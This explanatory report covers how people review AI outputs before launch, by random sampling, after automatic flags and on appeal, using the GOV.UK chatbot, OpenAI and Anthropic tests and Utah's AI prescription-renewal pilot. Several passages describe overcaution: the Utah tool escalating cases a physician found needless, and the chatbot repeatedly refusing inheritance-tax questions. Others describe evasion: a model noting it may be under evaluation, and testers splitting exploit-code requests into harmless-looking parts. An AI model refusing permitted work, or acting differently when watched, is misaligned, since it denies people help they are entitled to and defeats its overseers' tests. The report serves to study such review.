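# Human review of AI outputs before launch, by random sampling, after automatic flags and on appeal

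## The four tiers of human review and the measures used to judge them

In human review of AI outputs, people read what an AI system produces and judge it against written criteria. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a draft letter, a decision on a benefit claim or an action that an AI agent takes on a computer. The reviewers may be employees, contractors or outside experts. Organisations use their verdicts to decide whether to launch a system, to estimate how often it makes errors, to catch individual errors, and to correct the errors that users complain about. Each use has its own point of review, or tier.

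People can read only a small part of what a large system produces. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports on the AI agents that work inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. At that scale, choosing what reviewers see matters as much as their skill, and each of the four tiers is a different way of choosing.

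### The four tiers

Organisations carry out pre-launch review before they release a system to the public or change one already in service. Reviewers grade the system's outputs on test questions and try to provoke bad ones, and the organisation then decides whether the system is good enough to release. Errors do little harm at this stage because nobody outside the organisation has acted on them. However, the test questions are a guess at what users will ask. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that most such tests run in controlled settings and that a model can behave differently when it gets the same input twice. Some organisations therefore continue checking during the launch through staged release, in which people check every output at first and then fewer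 as results accumulate.

Random sampling begins once the system is live. Software randomly picks, say, one answer in every thousand, whether or not anyone has complained or suspected a problem. Reviewers read those answers, normally after the user has seen them. They can then estimate how often the system is wrong in real use, because the error rate in a random sample approximates the rate in all outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes daily samples of what people view on an online platform, explains that safety teams need figures for "what users actually experienced, not only what was reported". A sample of one in a thousand will miss nearly every individual error, so it is a poor way to catch them.

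The third tier is the review of flagged items. A flag marks an item as needing attention. A person can place one, but most come from a detector, which is software that scores each output or conversation for likely harm or error and flags everything above a chosen threshold. Passing an item to a reviewer, or from one reviewer to a more senior or specialised one, is called escalation. The reviewer decides whether the output is bad and what to do about it. Whether this happens before the output is delivered depends on the product. An office can hold back a flagged letter until someone clears it, while a chatbot that answers in seconds has usually delivered its answer before a reviewer sees it.

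An appeal starts when an affected person asks the organisation to look again at a decision or output that has already taken effect. The reviewer checks whether the organisation got that one case wrong. The usual measure is the overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the first decision reversed. Some of the figures AI companies publish are for appeals against account bans. Bans are based on the user's conduct rather than the model's answers, so a high overturn rate for bans is not evidence that the model answers badly.

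Governments have begun to require much of this. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, and must safely stop using any that fall short of the minimum practices, unless an official grants a waiver. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, a legal commentary, also lists ongoing monitoring with periodic human review among the practices, and a summary in the National Law Review includes remedies or appeals for the people affected. NIST's risk framework has similar provisions for after launch. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces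 its item on monitoring plans that include user feedback, appeal and override.

### Where the practices come from

These review methods are older than AI. Acceptance sampling came from factories. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised it, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while testing none risked malfunctions in battle. Dodge also wanted inspectors to check less as quality improved, which is the idea behind staged release. In medicine, Ernest Codman of Boston argued from about 1910 that hospitals needed records good enough to study their results, and the American College of Surgeons adopted its first hospital standard in December 1919. Medical review now uses both random sampling and triggers. In the RADPEER programme for radiologists, described in *Quantitative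 Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, a second physician rereads a random percentage of scans. The California hospital in *Code S* selects deaths, unexpected adverse outcomes and incident reports for review. Social media companies applied these methods to enormous volumes of text and images. Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) published its reviewers' guidelines and widened the right to appeal. Its *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compared randomly sampling viewed posts to measuring pollutants in air.

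### A running example

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day and 200 of them are seriously wrong. A detector scores every answer and flags 160 of these, along with 998 sound answers by mistake. These invented numbers make the tiers easier to compare.

| | Seriously wrong | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 160 | 998 | 1,158 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 98,802 | 98,842 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

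The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. The 998 correct answers that the detector flagged are false positives, and the 40 wrong answers that it let through are false negatives. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here 160 out of 1,158, or about 14%, so a reviewer will find a real error in roughly one of every seven flagged answers.

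Precision is only 14%, even though the detector flags just 1% of sound answers, because sound answers outnumber wrong ones by 499 to 1. At that ratio, the false alarms outnumber the real errors it catches. With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would be 62% for an assistant that was wrong 2% of the time, and below 2% for one that was wrong 0.02% of the time. Precision therefore depends on the base rate of errors as well as the detector, so a figure measured on one product will not carry over to another with a different base rate.

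Overall accuracy is a misleading summary of this table. The detector classifies 98,962 of the 100,000 answers correctly, or about 99%, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that when one category is rare, a classifier can reach high accuracy without ever finding a case of it. Anglin recommends reporting precision and recall together, since each leaves out the kind of error that the other measures.

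Both figures also change with the threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer false positives and more missed errors, but the same threshold can flag very different shares of outputs in different systems. In the experiment in *Beyond accuracy* (2026), one threshold flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs depending on the configuration, although the score extraction method may account for some of that spread. At 100,000 answers a day, those rates would produce 900 and 41,000 flags.

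In practice nobody at the organisation sees the whole table. Reviewers who read the flagged pile can fill in the table's top row, which is enough to calculate precision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a version of this in *Precision*. Its reviewers recheck a sample of the posts that the company has acted against and count how many really broke the rules. Recall also needs the bottom row, where the 40 missed errors lie among 98,842 unflagged answers, about one in 2,500. Facebook (2021) reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found over 97% before any user reported it. But the company wrote that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and it relied on random samples to measure that.

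### From a sample to an error rate

If reviewers read 2,000 of the day's answers, picked at random, and find 4 seriously wrong, the estimated base rate is 4 divided by 2,000, or 0.2%. Another sample of 2,000 might easily have contained 2 serious errors or 7, so the estimate needs a range. The usual range is a 95% confidence interval. If the organisation drew many samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Meta's *Prevalence* reports the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts as a range like this, giving the example of 0.18% to 0.20%, or 18 to 20 views in every 10,000.

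The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size. For 4 errors in 2,000 it runs from 0.004% to 0.40%. The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. With 3 errors instead of 4, the interval would start at an impossible value below zero, and with no errors it would have no width, wrongly implying that the error rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It behaves roughly as if the reviewers had seen four extra cases, two good and two bad, which pulls the estimate away from the extremes. For 4 errors in 2,000 it gives 0.08% to 0.51%, or between about 80 and 510 wrong answers a day. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model tests, found that the simple intervals fail on small test sets and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones.

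A range of 80 to 510 is wide, and narrowing it requires reading many more answers. If reviewers read five times as many answers and found 20 errors in 10,000, the Wilson interval would still run from 0.13% to 0.31%.

Recall is even harder to estimate, because only the bad cases count towards its sample size. Anglin gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of the relevant texts. If that figure is based on 300 relevant texts, the Wilson interval is 84% to 91%; if it is based on 30, the interval is 72% to 96%. In the running example, a random sample of 2,000 answers contains about four wrong ones, which is far too few to give a useful estimate of the detector's recall. Organisations that want to measure recall therefore have to use more sophisticated sampling methods.

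### When reviewers find no errors

Reviewers often find no failures, especially before a launch, when the test may have only a few hundred cases. Under the rule of three, if n randomly chosen cases show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 250 cases with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%, which would be 1,200 seriously wrong answers a day for the assistant in the example.

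If the true failure rate is p, a single case is sound with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which all n cases would be sound only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation for n above 30 and credit it to the statistician James Hanley, who published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983. They wrote for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without complications. None of the published series they checked included a major vascular injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds they calculated for the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations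 in one series to 12 in 100 in another.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how often a flawed system would pass. A model that fails 1% of the time has an 8% chance of passing 250 test cases without a failure, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 78% chance. The assistant in the example, with an error rate of 0.2%, would pass 250 random cases without an error about 61% of the time. An error-free result on 250 cases is therefore decent evidence against a failure rate of several per cent, but very weak evidence against one of 0.2%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.2% takes 1,500 cases without an error.

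The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Test writers often produce prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too, so each extra variant adds less information than an independent case would. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 250 cases are equivalent to about 132 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1.2% to roughly 2.3%, though Kaur treats the correction as a first approximation. Counting prompts instead of responses can also mislead. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 test prompts its Claude 2 model had given a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal, but the testers had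 drawn five responses to each prompt. Users receive responses, and readers cannot work out from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses scored worse than the refusal.

It also assumes that the cases come from the population that matters, which for a launch decision is the questions users will send. Nobody has seen those yet. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The attack prompts may still be close to what real attackers type, which the comparison did not test. But finding no errors on them puts no upper limit on the error rate in ordinary use, however large n is, unless there is a separate reason to think the two error rates are related. Random samples of live answers come from the right population, at least until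 the users or the model change. But the calculation still assumes that reviewers will recognise a wrong answer when they read it, and reviewers often disagree or miss things.

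## Review before launch

Before launch there are no live answers to sample, so an organisation has to create its own evidence. The team writes criteria and test questions, has experts grade the answers, tests the system against attacks, runs a pilot with a limited group of users, and then decides whether to release it. In practice the steps repeat, because each fix changes the system and the team has to run the earlier tests again.

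One of the best-documented cases is GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. When someone asks a question, software searches the guidance on the GOV.UK website for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The first prototype dates from July 2023, almost three years before the official launch.

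### Criteria and test questions

The developers set six criteria:

- groundedness: the answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages that the search found
- relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact matches GOV.UK
- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
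- reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

Separate criteria help developers find the cause of a bad answer. If the search finds the wrong page, the model can follow it faithfully and still mislead the user, so the answer passes on groundedness but fails on accuracy. Improving on one criterion can also make another worse. A chatbot that refused every difficult question would make few factual errors, but its answer rate would be low. The team therefore wanted each new version to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on any other.

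The developers tested changes on questions with known correct answers, partly with an LLM judge, a language model that grades an AI system's outputs. Subject experts and content designers from several departments also read conversation logs and assessed the answers. Automated tests are quick enough to repeat after every change. Experts are slower, but they can notice faults that nobody thought to test for.

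A company with an earlier product can take test questions from its past use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes tests on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. These tests are realistic but unusually hard. Developers can use them to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are much higher than in ordinary use.

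Hostile questions come from red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave. The red teams for GOV.UK Chat included the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The developers consulted the red teams when building two guardrails. One blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and the other checks the answer before the user sees it.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

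The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the results of two public pilots, the first on the web and the second a four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

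The 1,084 pairs are equivalent to about 5% of the questions in the web pilot, while the app review covered half of all questions. The team also studied how people used the answers. In 99 remote sessions, each participant worked through five timed tasks, and another 15 people kept diaries for a week.

During the web pilot, the chatbot could not confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, and some of those people got no answer. The developers changed the system to ask a clarifying question when the original is ambiguous. It now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

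Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, based on a mix of expert and automated grading. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of the question. So the 90% figure does not mean that one answer in ten was false, but a missing detail counts as much as a serious mistake. The figure may also leave out questions that got no answer. If 88% of in-scope questions get an answer and 90% of those answers are accurate, only about 79% of the questions get an accurate answer.

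The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot's guardrails stopped all 508 attempts by users to jailbreak it (trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response). By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6% for similar attempts. Members of the public in a pilot are probably less skilled than a determined attacker, and the count would not include a jailbreak that nobody noticed.

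According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the chatbot went live in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. In the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and it performed at the same level as in the recent pilot. The official launch followed on 14 May.

None of these three accounts gives a minimum accuracy score for releasing the chatbot. The Government Digital Service wrote that the findings made it confident enough to open up access, and that the chatbot scored higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The comparison is reasonable, since many people would otherwise ask one of those assistants. But setting a minimum score in advance is a better safeguard, because a team that has worked on a product for years has a strong incentive to decide that its latest score is good enough.

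### What an average score can hide

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot in May 2026. It asked common tax questions and found the chatbot less accurate than the official figure of 90%. The group published *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) in June, and Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) summarised the results for professionals in July. Some answers were good. For example, when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and pointed out that other factors might still require a return.

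The worst published answer was about capital gains tax, which is a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The testers asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe the tax, and the chatbot said no. Suppose the owner bought the house for £150,000 and it is worth £250,000 when they give it away. The tax rules generally treat the gift as if the house had been sold at market value, so the owner has made a gain of £100,000 even though the sister paid nothing. Whether tax is due on that gain depends on the owner's circumstances, but an owner who trusted the chatbot would not know to check.

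Another answer was right only if the person had little or no other taxable income, which the chatbot didn't say. The testers asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back a winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began with a confident no. But the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so someone with the same pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to pay it back. The chatbot suggested checking the threshold only later in its answer, where some readers could miss it.

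Which?, a consumer organisation, also found gaps in the chatbot's answers. When asked about rental income, the chatbot didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. It repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax. Users remain responsible for their tax even if they acted on a wrong answer, and Which? thinks it unlikely that they could use the chatbot's mistake to overturn a penalty.

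The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group did not publish an accuracy figure or the number of questions, and it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. Its test is good evidence that serious tax errors occur, but it cannot show how common they are. The test results are also compatible with the official score. For example, if a fifth of all questions are about tax, and the chatbot gets 70% of those and 95% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%. These topic figures are hypothetical because the government accounts give only the average over all topics.

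A large sample does not solve the problem unless reviewers break down the results by topic. At the same invented share, the 1,338 app answers would include about 268 on tax, enough to reveal a score of 70%. But capital gains might account for only 13 of those tax answers. If 9 of the 13 were accurate, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 42% to 87%, which is too wide to support a decision about that topic. Organisations can avoid this by testing extra questions on the topics where mistakes do the most harm, and by setting a separate pass mark for each.

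Averages also don't show how bad the worst answers are. The Open Data Institute tested several chatbots on questions about government services and found them generally accurate but with a "long tail" of answers that were significantly wrong. A release standard can therefore set two limits, one on errors of any kind and a much lower one on errors that could harm someone's health or finances.

### OpenAI's review of sensitive conversations

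The GOV.UK reviewers could check an answer against published guidance. When a chatbot replies to someone in distress, there is usually no official text to compare the reply with, so reviewers have to rely on professional judgement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated responses for safety and advised on what the chatbot should do. The work covered signs of psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

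OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To collect 677 such messages by random sampling, reviewers would have to read nearly seven million. The company therefore built tests from cases it chose because they were likely to produce bad responses.

Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 model and earlier models. The table shows their results alongside OpenAI's estimates for live use and the results of its automated tests.

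| | Reduction in undesired responses, graded by experts | Estimated reduction in live use | Automated test score, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% (n = 677) | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (n = 630) | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n = 507) | About 80% | 50% to 97% |

The experts compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns use the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded these tests and that OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were falling short. That choice lowers the old version's score, so it accounts for some of the jump from 27% to 92%.

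The expert figures are more modest and more convincing, but they are relative. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of responses to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. Those would be very different products to release, and a release standard needs the rate that remains after the reduction.

The experts reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses, which OpenAI described as fair reliability; two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. With that much disagreement, a rule such as "at least 95% of responses must be desirable" would be hard to apply, because the result would depend on which experts did the grading. Disagreement affects a comparison between two models less, provided the same experts grade both, because a strict reviewer is strict with both models.

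OpenAI launched the update on 3 October 2025 and published these results on 27 October, so the live-use estimates date from after the launch. It also promised to add mental health and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, and it included the new tests in its safety review before releasing GPT-5.1.

OpenAI has since compared its models with doctors on medical questions. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared those answers with the models' across 3,500 reviewed responses. According to Search Engine Journal, the panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model released in May 2026, higher than the physicians' on accuracy, communication and completeness, but OpenAI had not published the results for outside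 review. A human comparison makes a model's score easier to interpret, because even careful professionals leave things out.

### Expert review in a 2026 system card

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them describes human review for two purposes.

The first was to find out whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Specialists in those fields worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its refusals removed. They scored its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measured how feasible the resulting plan was. The biologists' median score for help was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable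 expert, which is a 3 on the help scale, but a third gave it 0.

Those three chemistry scores have a median of 3 but a mean of 2, so with a panel this small, the conclusion can depend on how the company combines the scores. The method matters less for Anthropic's main conclusion, because no expert has yet given any of its models a 4.

Anthropic had stated its thresholds beforehand. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having passed this threshold and applies safeguards that include real-time detectors and access controls. A model passes the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of this, citing weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert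 would catch. These thresholds determine which safeguards the company must have in place, whereas an error-rate threshold determines whether the product is good enough to release at all.

The second purpose was to check how the model handles sensitive or harmful conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user, including the user's aims and tactics. Another Claude model then plays that user over several turns, and Anthropic grades each conversation against criteria for that type of risk. The experts also read transcripts. In suicide and self-harm tests, the model responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations, against 54% for its predecessor, a difference well within the margins of error. The experts found from the transcripts that the model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope, even while discouraging it.

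Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction about this to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before each conversation in the company's chat app. It reported that this partly fixed the problem. With the app's full system prompt, the model responded appropriately in 94% of the self-harm conversations. The 60% figure is for the model without that prompt, which other companies can build into their own products. A company that does so cannot rely on the 94% figure and has to test its own version.

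Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, also spent about 74 hours trying to get the public version of the model, with its safeguards on, to write code that exploits known security flaws. It reported 11 possible successes. In 10 of them, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in 4 of those 10 they produced working attack code with help from a weaker model. A reviewer who graded each answer separately would have passed most or all of them. Reviewers need to see the whole sequence of requests to find this kind of failure, and even then they may miss work done on another company's system.

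### What testing before launch misses

The most obvious gap in review before launch is rare failures. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 had about a 13% chance of appearing among the 1,338 app answers that the GOV.UK team reviewed, but would be expected to occur once or twice among the 15,000 questions of the soft launch. Hard test cases help only with the dangers that reviewers can anticipate.

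Users and their questions also change. ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) reported a trial in which up to 15,000 people could ask GOV.UK Chat about business rules and support. By the launch, people could ask about topics from childcare to pensions, and after the soft launch demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. In the invented example above, if the share of tax questions doubled to two fifths, accuracy would fall from 90% to 85% even though the chatbot had not changed.

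Some evidence suggests that AI tools can perform worse in live use than in a pilot. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, found higher error rates in spot checks of the tool's live summaries than in its pilot. The finding does not show whether the cases, the tool or the checkers had changed.

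AI models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. References to a possible evaluation appeared in the model's written reasoning in 41% of samples at one of its highest reasoning settings, and in 51% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's published health scores on 22 September, after finding that it had misconfigured the tests.

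Finally, results go out of date when the system changes. The GOV.UK developers designed their chatbot to let them replace its language model as new ones appear, and an accuracy score for one model does not carry over to the next. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved some results and worsened others. Over seven weeks, the mental health score rose from 27% to 92%, but the score on OpenAI's extremism test fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of invented answers on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

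## Checking every output first, then fewer

In a staged release, reviewers keep checking every output after real users arrive, then gradually check fewer. They see real cases instead of invented ones, and in the first stage they can stop an error before it reaches anyone. Utah has tried this with an AI system that renews prescriptions, and has published the contract, some of the results and its medical board's objections.

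State law normally reserves renewals for licensed clinicians, so Doctronic, the company behind the system, needed a waiver from an office that can suspend state rules for a limited trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025, and the pilot started in January 2026.

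A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records, then either renews it for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew about 190 common medicines, including antidepressants and blood thinners, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs.

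### The three phases in Utah

The agreement counts its phases in patients:

- Phase one covers the first 250 patients. A Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two covers the next 1,000 patients. Renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- Phase three covers everyone after that. Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

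The biggest change for patients comes at the end of phase one. From the 251st patient on, physicians still read every decision, but they can no longer stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

Press accounts of the phases conflict. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with no doctor required, although phase one requires a physician to approve every prescription. Some reports put phase one at 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. The signed agreement contains neither rule. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, gives the same figures as the agreement for the first two phases. In April 2026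 the state still described phase two as physician review soon after each prescription, so the agreement's version is more reliable.

In every phase, some cases go to a physician. The software escalates cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or involve a possible complication. For example, it should escalate if pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician, which allows them to catch mistakes the software did not flag.

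Doctronic reports to the state every month on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each its physicians reviewed, and how often they agreed with the AI. The reports also include complaints, the physicians' observations and excerpts from a random sample of cases, and Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it learns about. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. Most of these figures measure agreement or how smoothly the service runs. Only the complaints and harm reports describe what happened to patients, and they depend on someone connecting a problem with the renewal and telling the company.

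### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give them as percentages, which are easier to follow as cases per 1,000.

| | Cases per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| First physician agreed (91% of the 720) | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
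| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated without recommending renewal (28%) | 280 |
| Physician agreed that the case needed more information (69% of the 280) | 193 |
| Physician found the AI overly cautious (31% of the 280) | 87 |

When the first physician did not agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI did not renew, the company arranged a telehealth appointment with a person, according to an extract from the state's data sheet in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

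None of these accounts gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one, so the total was probably in the hundreds, but one patient can renew several medicines and the state could extend phase one beyond 250 patients. If there were 250 cases, the AI recommended renewal in 180 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for the first physician's agreement is 86% to 94%.

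Measured against the first physician's opinion, the AI's decisions to escalate cases to a physician had a precision of 69% and a recall of about 75%. It escalated 193 of the 258 cases in which a physician wanted more information. Recall rises to 90% if only the 22 renewals that neither physician would approve count as misses. In phase three, those 22 would go to the pharmacy, and a later review of 5–10% of renewals would find one or two of them.

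The state's data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would save some patients an unnecessary appointment, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would have held back.

### How much the agreement figures prove

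The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the second physician saw a case only after the first had objected. The second opinion could therefore raise the approval rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, and had objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, summarizes the results differently, stating that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a sensible standard, since no system can match every physician when physicians differ. But second opinions on disputed cases alone cannot show how often two physicians agree in general. Supporting the claim would require a set of cases that two physicians judged independently, including ones the first physician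 approved.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the outputs, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. Even a reviewer with no such interest may accept a machine's recommendation too readily. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised this risk in a June letter and argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

Another problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had collected, and outside reviewers reading the same file would have the same gaps. A memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists what pharmacy records can leave out, including recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, and a recent pregnancy. If the patient doesn't mention the pregnancy, the AI and the physician can agree on a renewal that is wrong.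 The office acknowledges that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose. It also notes that in ordinary practice, covering clinicians often approve refills with little individual review.

Rare harm could also go undetected. By the rule of three, even if none of 250 cases led to a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Spread evenly over 190 medicines, 250 patients would be fewer than two per medicine, and the 1,250 patients in the first two phases would be fewer than seven. In practice, a few popular medicines will account for many of the renewals, and some of the riskier ones may hardly appear. The press reports mistakenly described a quota for each class of drug, which would have partly solved this problem.

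The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the AI working with physicians, but less so about the AI alone, because physicians could stop its mistakes. The ratings are more relevant to phase two, since they cover the renewals that would have gone out without a physician's approval.

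### The call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories wrote that the Board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also disputed that refills are routine, arguing that each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a medicine no longer works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

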